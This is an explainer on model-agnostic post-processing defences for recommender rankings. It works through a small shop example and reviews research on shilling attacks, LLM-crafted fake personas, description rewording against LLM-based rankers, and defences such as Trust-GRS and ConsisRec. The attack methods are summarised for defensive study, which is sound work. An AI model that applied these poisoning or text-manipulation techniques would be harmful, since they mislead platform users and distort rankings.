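# Post-processing defences for recommender rankings that work with any base model

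## How a recommender's ranking is made and how it is distorted

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person is most likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops, streaming services, news sites and social networks all use recommender systems. Most of these systems work from records of who bought, watched, rated or clicked what. Anyone who can open an account can add to those records. Some people do so to promote a product or a political message, and many more add misleading records by accident.

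One way to protect the rankings is to leave the existing system, called the base recommender, unchanged and add a post-processing defence. This is a layer that takes the base recommender's output and returns a corrected list. The defence is model-agnostic if it needs no knowledge of the base recommender's internal structure and can therefore work with any base recommender.

### From records to a list

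Take a shop with five customers and seven items, where a 1 marks a purchase. Item T is new and nobody has bought it.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | | |
| Cara | | 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Dan | 1 | | 1 | | 1 | | |
| Eli | | | 1 | 1 | | 1 | |

The base recommender scores every empty cell. For now, it uses a simple, old-fashioned rule that counts the purchases Ana shares with each of an item's buyers and adds up the counts. Ana shares two purchases with each of Ben, Cara and Dan, and one with Eli. Ben, Cara and Eli own D, so D scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Only Dan owns E, which scores 2. Only Eli owns F, which scores 1. T scores 0.

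The base recommender then sorts the items and passes on the L highest-scoring ones, the candidate list. Ana sees only the first K of these, the top-K list, with K smaller than L. If L is 3 and K is 2, her candidate list is D, E, F and she sees D and E. Real lists are longer. *Robust Recommendation against Shilling Attacks via List Consistency and Counterfactual Neighbor Analysis* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 candidates to fill 20 places. A post-processing defence can move any of the remaining candidates, such as F, into the top-K list, but it can't restore an item that never reached the candidate list.

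Real systems mostly get their scores by training. In matrix factorisation, every user and every item has a short list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. The score is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Training adjusts the vectors until the scores are near 1 where the table has a 1 and near 0 where it is blank. The blanks usually count for less, since a blank may only mean that the user never came across the item.

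Graph-based recommenders treat the same table as a network that links each customer to each item they bought. He, Li and colleagues (2020) reduced this approach to its essentials in *LightGCN*, a model now commonly used to test attacks and defences. LightGCN replaces each user's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of that user's items, and each item's vector with a weighted sum of its users' vectors. The weight on a link is 1/√(n_u × n_i), where n_u is how many items the user has and n_i is how many users the item has. Ana has three items, A, B and C. A and B have three buyers each and C has four, so her new vector is 0.33 of A's plus 0.33 of B's plus 0.29 of C's. The model repeats this for a few rounds, averages the vectors from all the rounds, and scores by inner product as before. The counting rule is a cruder way of using the same links, since Ana's score of 5 for item D is the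 number of three-step routes from Ana to D, each passing through a shared purchase and another customer.

### One fake account

The seller of T opens an account under the name Zed and buys A, B, C, D and T. This is a shilling attack, in which an attacker injects fake user profiles to change what genuine users see. It is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model trains on. T is the target item, the one the attacker wants to promote or, in other attacks, demote.

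*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a fake profile into the target item, "selected" items that make the account resemble ordinary users, and "filler" items that pad it out. Zed's selected items are the shop's four best-sellers, which makes this a bandwagon attack. An attacker needs only a popularity chart to carry it out, not inside knowledge.

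Zed shares three purchases with Ana, so T's score for her jumps from 0 to 3 and overtakes E.

| | Top two before | Top two after | T's score after | T's place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | D, E | D, T | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | C, E | C, T | 3 | 2nd |
| Cara | A, F | A, T | 3 | 2nd |
| Dan | B, D | B, D | 2 | 3rd |
| Eli | B, A | B, A | 2 | 3rd |

(E and F tie for Ben before the attack, and alphabetical order breaks the tie.) After the attack, T is on all five candidate lists, though Dan and Eli don't see it. E is still third on Ana's candidate list, so a later layer could put it back among the items she sees, but F is no longer on her list.

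Zed's purchases damage the counting rule's ranking immediately, but they have no effect on a trained model until its next training run. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Recommender System* that collaborative filtering methods, which infer one person's taste from other people's behaviour, often can't handle a new user or item until the model updates. That is why most research on robustness deals with corrupted training data.

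### Measuring the damage

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of each user's real choices and checking whether the recommended list contains them. Recall@K is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top-K list. If Ana's hidden purchases are D and E, and the attack pushes one of them out of her top two, her Recall@2 falls from 1 to 1/2.

NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also accounts for order. A hit in place j scores 1/log₂(j + 1), which is 1 for first place and 0.63 for second, and NDCG is the total score divided by the highest possible total. After the attack Ana's list is D, T, so her NDCG@2 is 1/(1 + 0.63) = 0.61. If the list were T, D, her recall would still be 1/2 but her NDCG would be 0.63/1.63 = 0.39. The system's clean accuracy is the average of measures like these over users when there is no attack.

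Target exposure is the number of genuine users who have the target item in their top-K list. Here it goes from 0 to 3. Zed's own list doesn't count. Many papers divide by the number of genuine users, which gives 0.6 here, and call the result a hit ratio or exposure rate. The small print varies. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, for instance, use five target items at once and count a hit when at least one of them appears, so figures from different papers rarely line up. (Other measures, of how far whole lists shift, matter mostly for testing a defence.)

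Accuracy is a poor way to detect an attack, because recall may barely change whether the attack succeeds or fails. If the other four customers each have one hidden purchase, and it is at the top of their lists both before and after the attack, average recall falls only from 1.0 to 0.9 while T reaches 60% of the customers. Mo and colleagues tested an attack on MovieLens-1M, a public set of a million film ratings from about 6,000 people. When they added 1% fake accounts that paired the target items with random films, LightGCN's Recall@20 fell only from 0.2563 to 0.2545. They did not report exposure, so the attack may have failed. That is quite likely, because in Xie and colleagues' experiments on the same ratings, a random attack of the same size left LightGCN's hit ratio unchanged at 4.2%.

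### What injected profiles can achieve

Zed is one fake account against five genuine ones, a ratio of 20%. Any large platform would notice that, but profiles this simple need about that many fake accounts to affect a graph model. In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) promoted nine films on a simulated service running LightGCN, a graph model, using bandwagon profiles much like Zed's. Up to a ratio of 15%, the target's share of the places in genuine users' lists did not change. At 20% it rose by about 0.002 at most, and at 25% by about 0.035. The rise at 25% is larger than it looks, because one item can take at most 0.1 of the places in a list of ten.

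Attacks with better-designed profiles need far fewer accounts. Attackers usually train a substitute for the victim's model and adjust the fake purchases until the target item ranks higher in the substitute, hoping the effect will transfer to the real model, though often much of it doesn't. Xie and colleagues improve the transfer by looking for a slightly altered version of the substitute on which the attack works worst, then optimising the attack against that version. With 1% fake accounts, their best variant raised the share of MovieLens users who saw a target in LightGCN's top 20 from 4.2% to 6.6%, a relative increase of more than half, but over 93% of users still didn't see one.

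Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, reduced the number of fake accounts further. Their fake profiles first promote a "trigger" item that the intended audience would readily accept, and pair it with the target so that the target rises too. On Amazon book data with about 22,000 users, the target began in nobody's top 20, and ten fake accounts put it in the top 20 for 1.14% of the intended audience. An earlier injection method with the same number of accounts had no success. Mao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using few accounts does not by itself get an attacker past registration checks or fraud detection.

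Fake accounts have also become harder to detect. Gu and colleagues had a language model invent a persona for each fake account, then choose, rate and review products in character. With 5% fake accounts, the target product appeared in 18.9% of the top-10 lists produced by a matrix factorisation model on Amazon book data. An old rule-based attack did equally well on that model, but on a neural version it reached 2.0% of lists, compared with 5.5% for the personas. The personas were also the hardest accounts for two detection methods to identify. Language models seem to improve an attack's consistency and disguise more than its strength.

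Injected histories have their largest effects on generative recommenders, a newer design. These recommenders write out the identifier of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, instead of scoring a fixed set of items. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) injected histories in which a popular item comes immediately before the target, making up 1% of the training data. For users who had just interacted with the popular item, the target's rate of appearing in the top ten rose by 43 percentage points on one Amazon dataset, 34 on another and 10 on a short-video dataset. Without the popular item in front, the same number of injected histories added at most 1.3 points. Averaging exposure over all users can hide such an attack, because it affects only those who have just interacted with the popular item.

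### Distortion without fake accounts

Suppose Zed never existed, and Ben and Cara are friends of the seller who agree to buy T. Ana shares two purchases with each of them, so T scores 4 for her and ranks second, higher than Zed's single account could push it. The distortion again enters through the interaction records, but there is no fake profile to delete.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied the case of music fans who each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist of their own. They trained a model that the streaming service Deezer had used in production on a public set of Spotify playlists. As few as 60 playlists could give the song up to 25 times the share of recommendations that its share of the training data would predict. Fans achieved this by placing the song next to carefully chosen tracks, for example just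 before a very popular one. Putting it at the same position in every playlist did almost nothing. Other artists lost little. It is debatable whether a platform should correct for this at all, and a defence that suppresses every sudden surge of shared interest will affect these fans as well as fraudsters.

Rewriting an item's text can also distort a ranking. In the shop above, renaming T changes nothing, because no score depends on a name. But recommenders built on language models use titles, descriptions and reviews, and the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats that text as a way to promote or demote items. If a language model processes descriptions while it ranks, an edit affects the scoring without any retraining. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes such an attack, in which short, plausible additions to a product's description raise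 its rank. If the system also trains on the text, the edit can affect training too.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, combine both routes by rewording the target's title in the style of popular items, while staying close to its meaning, and adding fake purchase histories. The attacker needs only a limited number of queries, not the victim's model or its instructions. Another survey, *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), describes rewording as the more practical threat to language-model recommenders because large-scale injection costs too much.

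*VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks systems that train on both the text and the pictures users post. Changing only one of the two tends to fail because the other still ties the item to its original meaning. Changing both put the target item in the top 20 for 73% of genuine users on average across four datasets, 52 percentage points more than the next best attack. These tests used research models, but no fake-purchase attack described above comes near that level of exposure.

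Finally, unintended noise also distorts rankings. People click by accident and buy presents for others, and these records enter the table just as Zed's did. Before the attack, Cara's second recommendation was F, based only on Eli's one purchase. If Eli bought F as a gift, that recommendation was a mistake.

All of these distortions happen before the base recommender sorts its scores, so a post-processing defence can act only on the results. In the shop, F reached Cara's list with a score of 2 because of one customer, and T reached Ana's with a score of 3 because of one fake account. A layer that demotes items with little support will remove T from Ana's list, but it will also remove F from Cara's, even if Eli bought F for himself and Cara would have loved it.

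## Deciding whether the defence should be separate from the model

The shop records Zed's purchases, trains a model on its records, and uses the model's scores to rank the items in Ana's list. A defender can step in at any of these points. A post-processing defence steps in only at the end, which makes it easy to install. But by then much of the evidence against Zed is gone, because Ana's list doesn't show how T reached second place.

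### Four places to act

The most direct defence is to find Zed's account and delete it before training. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps. First, a filter that takes little compute flags users whose histories are unusually similar to someone else's, or who concentrate on unpopular items. A small language model then labels each flagged user real or fake, based on the titles and descriptions of everything they have interacted with. The defender needs the full interaction history, text for every item and control over the training data, but doesn't have to change the recommender.

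SemanticShield caught more than 99% of fake users on average across six attacks on film, news and clothing data. It wrongly flagged between 0.07% and 0.51% of genuine users, depending on the dataset. These rates are excellent, but only about 1% of the accounts were fake. On the clothing data, where the system wrongly flagged 0.51%, it flags 51 of every 10,000 genuine users alongside about 100 fakes, so a third of the deleted accounts belong to real customers. When there is no attack, every deleted account belongs to a real customer. Detectors can also become outdated quickly. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), the accuracy of one standard detector falls from 0.94 on an older attack to 0.39 on a new one.

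Since some fakes will always get through, a defender can also change the training so that they do less harm. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (2025) treats this as a second line of defence behind detection. In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues train three recommenders together. When two of them confidently predict the same rating for an item that a user hasn't rated, that rating becomes extra training data for the third, which is meant to make it harder to mislead. This method deletes no records and leaves each model's structure unchanged, but the defender has to control the whole training process and train three models instead of one.

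Another option is to fine-tune the model, which means adjusting it after training. The remaining option is to leave the model alone and correct its lists. ConsisRec, a system by Mo and colleagues, does this by demoting items that have little support in similar users' lists.

### Fine-tuning works with many models but changes them

*FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that small changes in the training data can rearrange everyone's recommendations. It applies to sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the earlier ones. FINEST first stores the trained model's ranked lists as a reference. It then trains the model further, deleting, replacing or inserting a random 1% of the interactions in every pass through the data, and penalises differences between the new lists and the reference.

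For two neighbouring items on the reference list, the penalty is max(0, s₂ − s₁ + 0.1), where s₁ is the new score of the item that should come first and s₂ is the new score of the item below it. If the new scores are 0.90 and 0.85, the order is still right but the gap is too small, so the penalty is 0.05. If the two items swap scores, it rises to 0.15. A similar term stops items from further down the list from climbing into the protected part.

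Deleting a random 0.1% of the training interactions left one music recommender's top-ten lists with only about four of their original songs. With FINEST, the lists kept about eight, and accuracy on undisturbed data rose slightly. The gain was smaller for the least stable model when the deletions were chosen to do the most damage, with overlap rising from about two items in ten to between three and four.

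FINEST preserves whatever ranking it starts from, so if Zed's purchases were already in the data, T would be second on Ana's reference list and the fine-tuning would help to keep it there. Oh et al. also point out that some lists should change, such as a new user's, because the user has so few interactions that each one should affect the recommendations.

*PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a news recommender to resist publishers who reword headlines to climb the rankings. The recommender is trained on headlines rewritten by several language models, and learns to give the original and rewritten versions the same score for the same reader. Training starts from a clean copy of the model and takes two passes through the data. In the test where the attack was most successful, rewording raised an article's rank for 61% of reader–article pairs before the defence and 55% after it.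 If rewording moved articles at random, the figure would be about 50%. The average number of promoted articles in a reader's top 50 fell from 0.315 to 0.235. PACT beat two other defences in all nine combinations of attack and model, and kept its lead when the attackers retrained against it. Measures of ranking quality under attack changed by between −1.3% and +0.7%.

Both groups call their methods model-agnostic, which is reasonable, because FINEST suits any sequential recommender and PACT worked on three different news models. But both methods need the training data and the model's parameters, and both produce a new model. They are therefore not post-processing defences, and a shop that rents its recommender can't use them. The label "plug-in" is equally ambiguous. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) presents a plug-in module for different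 recommenders, but the module is a fraud detector that becomes part of the recommendation system.

### What the defender can reach

The defender's access level, meaning how much the defender can see or do, is what matters for a layer that leaves the base recommender unchanged.

| Access level | What the defender can do | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read lists | See users' candidate lists | Compare the lists of similar users |
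| Read scores | See the number behind each candidate | Set a cutoff with the help of held-out feedback |
| Query repeatedly | Send slightly altered requests | Find items whose position is unstable |
| Replay the rating history | Recompute predictions from stored ratings | Limit how far one rater can move a prediction |
| Retrain | Run the base recommender's training on chosen data | Let many copies of the model vote |

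The table lists levels of access roughly from least to most, but a level doesn't always include the ones above it. For example, a shop that rents its recommender may own every sales record but never see the scores the recommender gives items.

A defender can retrain the base recommender without breaking the rule that it stays unchanged, as long as they run the existing training program on different data and combine the outputs afterwards. A built-in defence breaks this rule because it requires rewriting the training program.

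### The case for keeping the defence separate

If the shop's vendor returns 40 items for each customer and reveals nothing else, the shop can't change the training, however good the published methods are. Mo and colleagues point out that defences tied to a particular model require detailed knowledge of the recommender's internals and changes to them, so they can't be used where the recommender is fixed, proprietary or costly to retrain.

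Even a company that owns the whole recommender system has reason to avoid retraining it. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025) describes retraining or fine-tuning an entire system built on a large language model as extremely time-consuming. Its method instead cleans a user's history just before the model processes it. Like post-processing, this is meant to avoid retraining, though it changes the model's input rather than its output.

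Large platforms also run more than one recommender. The home page, the "customers also bought" box and the weekly email may each use a different model run by a different team. A defence layer that needs only candidate lists can serve all three. If one team replaces its graph model with a generative one, the layer can still be used without a redesign, though its settings may need adjusting. A defence that reweights the links in a graph can't be used with the new model because it has no graph.

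A separate defence can also be changed without retraining the model. If a new kind of fraud appears, the defence's owner can tighten a threshold the same day, compare the lists before and after, and reverse the change if it goes wrong. A change to a built-in defence has to wait for the next training run, and its effect is then hard to isolate because the lists can change a great deal for other reasons. In a study by Oh and colleagues, a music recommender replaced more than half of a typical top ten after losing 0.1% of its data.

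Building a defence into the model also does not guarantee that it will work. GraphRfi, an earlier system, combined recommendation with fraud detection. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* presents an attack that defeats it, and a replacement detector that allows for possible errors in the labels marking users as honest or fraudulent.

Mo and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that built-in defences assume an attack is happening, and so may waste computation and reduce accuracy when there isn't one. That can happen, but it isn't unique to built-in defences. A post-processing layer that removes F from Cara's list also does harm when there is no attack.

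### What the training process reveals

The argument for building the defence into the model is that training exposes differences between real and fake accounts that don't appear in the final lists. A built-in defence also lets the defender stop the damage from spreading instead of repairing every list afterwards.

*Anti-FakeU* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces the weakness of graph-based recommenders to the way they combine neighbours' vectors. A fake record affects its neighbours in the first round of combining, their neighbours in the next, and so on. Anti-FakeU builds a second graph that connects users to each other, looks for patterns of malicious behaviour in it, and trains a detector together with the recommender. It then uses the estimated probability that an account is fake to limit how far that account's influence can spread.

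Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, found a signal during training that helps distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones. Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly its current scores fit the data. When they trained LightGCN on film data containing fake accounts, the loss on the fake accounts fell faster in the early stages than the loss on genuine ones, for all nine attacks they tried. They guess that the fake accounts are easy to fit because they are few and similar to one another.

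Deleting the users with the lowest loss works badly. After five passes through the data, the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss were all fake, but nearly a fifth of the lowest 5% were genuine. As Mu and colleagues deleted more users, the model's accuracy fell by up to 41%, and the target items still appeared in people's lists because a few fake users remained.

Trust-GRS therefore uses the 0.5% only as a clue. If ten accounts like Zed's each buy T and a different handful of best-sellers, T has the most buyers among them, even though the best-sellers have far more buyers in the whole shop. Trust-GRS ranks the items within the suspicious group using PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. This gives each item a probability of being a target, and items above 0.6 count as targets. Every user, including those outside the group,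 then gets a suspicion score equal to the average for that user's items.

During training, Trust-GRS multiplies LightGCN's usual weight on each link by the estimated probability that the neighbour is genuine. A neighbour with zero probability of being genuine therefore passes nothing on. Some newer graph models also use contrastive learning, which compares two altered versions of the graph and pushes the vectors of different users and items apart. This tends to help attackers, so Trust-GRS changes that part of the training too.

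Mu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on three datasets, with 5% fake accounts and LightGCN as the base model. Trust-GRS reduced the targets' hit ratio in the top 50 to zero in all 36 combinations, and Anti-FakeU did so in 17. But even without a defence, the hit ratio never exceeded 1.3%, or 0.3% on two of the datasets, so there was little for a defence to prevent. The better evidence comes from four models with contrastive learning, where two of the strongest attacks reached hit ratios of up to 9.5% and Trust-GRS also reduced those to zero.

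All the targets were unpopular items that had not been recommended to anyone before the attack. A method that stops a suspect item from ever being recommended gets a perfect score on such a test, but it could also ruin an honest product that someone else's fake accounts happened to buy. The results were also sensitive to the threshold. Without it, three of the stronger attacks still had some success on MovieLens. As Mu and colleagues lowered it, genuine data began to count as fake, and accuracy under one attack fell by up to 31%. They report little effect on accuracy when the data contain no fakes.

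Mu and colleagues call their setting "black-box", meaning the defender knows nothing about the attack. The defender still needs to see each user's loss during training and to change how the model combines vectors.

A separate layer might be able to use some of this information. The losses come from training on the interaction records, so a shop that rents its recommender but owns its sales data could train its own LightGCN, run the first stage of Trust-GRS on that model, and pass the list of suspect items to an output layer. This might not work as well, since the profiles that LightGCN fits most easily aren't necessarily the ones that influenced the vendor's model.

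### What correcting the output can't do

After Zed's purchases, Ana's scores are 8 for D, 3 for T, 2 for E and 1 for F. Squaring them gives 64, 9, 4 and 1, which leaves the order unchanged. Every strictly increasing function g keeps the order, because g(a) is greater than g(b) exactly when a is greater than b. Rescaling one user's scores, or converting them into probabilities, therefore can't change that user's list. A cutoff doesn't help either, because any cutoff that removes T also removes E. To put E above T, the layer must use information about the items besides their scores for Ana, such as whether they appear in similar customers' lists.

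The layer also can't use an item it never receives. If a user has ten relevant items and seven of them are on the candidate list, recall can't exceed 0.7 however good the layer is. In general,

Recall@K ≤ (relevant items on the candidate list) / (all the user's relevant items).

The remedy is a longer candidate list. In Ana's case, one more place would bring back F. If an attack only lifts m targets, it pushes at most m other items off the list, so m extra places are enough to keep them all. That may not be enough for real attacks, which can also move items other than the targets. Zed also bought D, which raised D's score for Ana from 5 to 8, and fake profiles on a large platform can move many such items. Longer lists also take more computation to process.

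The most basic problem is that different situations can produce the same list. Suppose Zed never existed, and Ben and Cara found T on their own and liked it. Ana's scores are then 5 for D, 4 for T, 2 for E and 1 for F, so her candidate list is D, T, E. This is the same list she gets when Zed attacks. Ana should probably see T when the interest is real but not when Zed attacks, but a layer that receives only her list must treat both cases the same way.

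Randomness doesn't solve this problem. If the layer shows T with probability p whenever it receives D, T, E, then its error rate is p when Zed is responsible and 1 − p when Ben and Cara are. The two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount.

More access helps because it separates cases that look the same in a list. Ana's scores are 8, 3 and 2 in one case and 5, 4 and 2 in the other, and the purchase records show that T's only buyer is a new account. But some cases are identical at every access level. If a real customer had made the same purchases as Zed, the purchase records would be the same, and so would the training losses if the model started from the same random values. Neither Trust-GRS nor an output layer could tell these cases apart without outside evidence, such as payment details or a record of which device opened the account.

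### Whether the evidence from fairness research carries over

Strong evidence from another field, algorithmic fairness, shows that correcting a model's output can be as good as changing its training. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) studied classifiers that use survey data to predict outcomes such as income or health insurance coverage. Such a classifier gives each person a score and applies a cutoff, and its error rates often differ between racial groups. Post-processing reduces the difference by setting a separate cutoff for each group. Many researchers had assumed that this method was too simple to be the best, and had published hundreds of papers offering improvements.

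Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, some with methods that altered the data, some with methods that altered the training and some with no fairness constraint. They then adjusted the cutoffs of the most accurate model on each dataset, and the result matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the competing methods often started from better base models, and because researchers required exact equality between groups from post-processing but not from the alternatives.

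Cruz and Hardt's result does not carry over to attacks on recommenders. They explain it with an older theorem, which says that if the original scores are already close to the best possible, post-processing them gives something close to the best possible fair classifier. A poisoned recommender does not meet that condition, because the attacker has corrupted the scores.

Their post-processor also uses each person's group membership, a kind of information that Ana's scores lack. Without it, a single cutoff for everyone would not change the order of the scores. The equivalent for a recommender would be a label showing which items fake accounts had promoted, and anyone who had that label could simply remove the items. Finally, Cruz and Hardt set their cutoffs on held-out data with known outcomes, but a recommender's held-out feedback may include the attacker's clicks.

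Cruz and Hardt's way of comparing fairness methods applies to recommender defences. A post-processing layer that halves target exposure and reduces clean accuracy by 1% isn't necessarily worse than a built-in defence that eliminates exposure and reduces accuracy by 10%. A fair test would start both from the same base recommender and adjust them until they reduce accuracy by the same amount. It would also try them together, since on three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model Cruz and Hardt found, which they then post-processed, came from a fairness method that alters the data or the training.

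### Choosing by access level

1. If the defender can change how the base recommender trains, and expects to be able to do so after the next change of model, a built-in defence is the better starting point. For injected profiles and a graph-based recommender, Trust-GRS has the best results of the methods described here. An output layer can still help between training runs.

2. If the parameters are available but changing the original training is impractical, fine-tune the model. FINEST suits small disturbances in the data and PACT suits reworded headlines. Either should start from a model that the defender has reason to think is clean.

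3. If the base recommender has to stay as it is, write down two situations that the layer must treat differently, such as one fake account and two keen customers. Then go down the table of access levels, skipping any that aren't available, and stop at the first one where the two situations produce different data. If there isn't one, the shop needs better checks on its accounts, because no output layer will solve the problem.

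4. Before building the layer, use past data to measure how many of the items that people went on to choose were on their candidate lists. If it is only seven in ten and the shop needs nine, get longer lists first.

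## Reranking by agreement between users' lists

A shop that can see its recommender's candidate lists, but not the scores behind them, can still compare users' lists. If people with similar tastes want similar things, an item on Ana's list looks out of place when it is missing from the lists of people like her. ConsisRec (Mo et al.) tries to demote such items.

Mo and colleagues presented this method at DEIM2026, a Japanese data engineering conference, on 1 March 2026. They call their one experiment preliminary, and no fuller version seems to have followed by December 2026. But the equations can be checked by hand, and they have a basic problem. A successful attack puts its target on many users' lists, which makes the target look well supported.

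### From 40 candidates to 20 recommendations

ConsisRec first takes each user's 40 highest-scoring items from the base recommender and links the user to them. The resulting network is like LightGCN's, except that its links represent recommendations instead of purchases.

Every user and item then gets a vector of random numbers and a risk score r of 0. The layer updates the vectors in rounds, using these two rules:

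new vector of user u = sum, over the items i on u's list, of γ_i / √(L × n_i) × (vector of i)

new vector of item i = sum, over the users u who have i on their lists, of γ_u / √(L × n_i) × (vector of u)

Here L is the length of a candidate list and n_i is the number of lists that item i is on. The only addition to LightGCN's rule is γ, a trust weight that shrinks as the risk score grows:

γ = max(0, 1 − σ(0.7 × r)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

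The layer runs three rounds and averages the vectors as LightGCN does.

The risk scores come from a stability test. The layer hides a random 30% of the links, recomputes the final vectors and measures how far each one has moved. It does this three times and takes the average distance, Δ. It then updates the risk score:

r ← 0.9 × r + 0.1 × Δ

If Ana's vector moves by 0.3 on average, her risk score rises from 0 to 0.03. If it moves by 0.3 again in the next pass, the score rises to 0.057, and with further moves of the same size it approaches 0.3. Mo and colleagues expect fake accounts to move further than genuine ones. The layer reduces how much a suspicious account passes on to its neighbours, but never deletes the account.

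The vectors start out random, and the layer then trains them. For each user, it repeatedly picks an item i that the user has bought and an item j that the user hasn't, and adjusts the vectors to reduce −ln σ(score of i − score of j). This loss is 0.13 when i scores 2 points higher than j and 2.13 when i scores 2 points lower. A further term penalises large vectors.

Once training ends, the layer scores each user's 40 candidates by inner product and shows the top 20.

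### One round by hand

After Zed's attack on the shop, the candidate lists of four of the customers, in the base recommender's order, are:

| | Candidate list |
|---|---|
| Ana | D, T, E |
| Ben | C, T, E |
| Cara | A, T, F |
| Dan | B, D, T |

This example leaves out Eli to keep the arithmetic short, and uses each customer's row of the purchase table as their starting vector. Ana's vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for items A to F. The inner product of two customers' vectors is the number of items they both bought, so Ana scores 3 with herself and 2 with each of the others. ConsisRec would learn its vectors instead, but it should also give similar vectors to people who buy similar things.

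All risk scores are 0 at the start, so every trust weight is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. Each list has three items.

- T is on all four lists, so each link has weight 0.5/√(3 × 4) = 0.144. T's new vector is 0.144 × (Ana + Ben + Cara + Dan), and its inner product with Ana's vector is 0.144 × (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 1.30.
- D is on Ana's and Dan's lists, so each link has weight 0.5/√(3 × 2) = 0.204. Its inner product with Ana's vector is 0.204 × (3 + 2) = 1.02.
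- E is on Ana's and Ben's lists, and also gets 1.02.

T was second on Ana's list and is now first. The same calculation for the other three gives:

| | Top two before this round | Top two after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | D, T | T, D |
| Ben | C, T | T, E |
| Cara | A, T | T, A |
| Dan | B, D | D, T |

Alphabetical order breaks the ties. Three of the four customers saw T before, and now all four do. Ben also loses C, which had by far the highest score on his original list, because nobody else's list includes it.

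The full layer adds terms that depend on the items' own trained vectors, so it could still produce a different order. But the part of the score that measures agreement favours the attacker here. Counting lists gives T more support than any other item in the shop, even though its only buyer is fake and counting buyers would give it almost none.

### When agreement helps the attacker

The sums above simplify to a general rule. The support that an item gets in one round is

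0.5 × √(n/L) × (average similarity between the user and the n users who have the item on their lists)

For T and Ana this is 0.5 × √(4/3) × 2.25 = 1.30, as before. An item therefore scores higher when it is on more lists and when those lists belong to people more similar to the user. An item on 80 lists scores higher than an item on 20 lists unless the people who list it are, on average, less than half as similar to the user as those who list the other item.

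ConsisRec should therefore do best against noise and failed attacks, which leave an item on a few lists belonging to people with little in common. A successful attack puts its targets on many more lists. In the strongest attack that Xie and colleagues ran against LightGCN, about 400 MovieLens users (6.6%) saw at least one of the five targets, so the average target was on at least 80 lists and would not have looked isolated. The average film in the 3,232-film catalogue was on only 37.

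An attacker can also raise the similarity part of the rule. Mao and colleagues tested one setting in which the intended audience was a cluster of users with similar histories. Xie and colleagues tested attacks on a single group, such as women, that try to leave everyone else's lists unchanged. If such an attack works, the target's supporters resemble one another, which is ConsisRec's sign of a good recommendation. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) reports a related result, in which fake users pulled target items closer to normal users in the model's vector space.

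One possible repair is to divide by the number of lists instead of its square root, so that only the average similarity counts. Ana's figures become 2.25 for T and 2.5 for both D and E, and T drops out of her top two. This change gives all four customers the same top two they had before the attack.

It does so for a bad reason, which is that a user's own list counts as support and Cara is most similar to herself. An item that is only on her list gets the highest possible average, so F scores very well even if it is there only because Eli bought a gift. The repair therefore rewards items for being on one list instead of many. Leaving out the user's own list doesn't solve the problem either, because T, D and E then tie at 2 for Ana.

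### Whether unstable vectors identify fake accounts

The stability test is meant to catch fake accounts that list agreement misses. Mo and colleagues give no measurements showing that fake accounts' vectors move further than those of genuine accounts, and there are reasons to doubt that they do.

New customers have as many links in this network as anyone else, because the layer links every user to 40 candidates, however little they have bought. How stable a user looks depends on how many other lists those candidates are on. If all item vectors have length 1 and each of a user's candidates is on n lists, hiding 30% of the links and recounting the rest moves the user's first-round vector by about 0.33/√n. The vector of a user whose candidates are each on 4 lists therefore moves five times as far as that of a user whose candidates are each on 100.

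That makes people with unusual tastes look suspicious and people who get the same popular items as everyone else look safe. A bandwagon account, which buys popular items, would probably look safe too. Training changes the lengths of the vectors, so this tendency might not hold everywhere and needs checking on real data.

Items with few links don't look less stable than items with many. Under the same assumptions, an item's first-round vector moves by about 0.03 to 0.05 whether it is on 20 lists or 500, because the square root in the link weights cancels out the number of links. The movement is nearer 0.03 when the item's supporters are alike, so a target promoted to similar users looks slightly safer than one promoted to dissimilar users. *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024) describes a related pattern in graph networks that classify nodes. Poorly connected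 nodes often had more variable vectors than well-connected ones when the network averaged over neighbours, but less variable vectors when it used square-root weights like ConsisRec's. Averaging, the repair suggested above for list agreement, might therefore make genuine niche items look suspicious.

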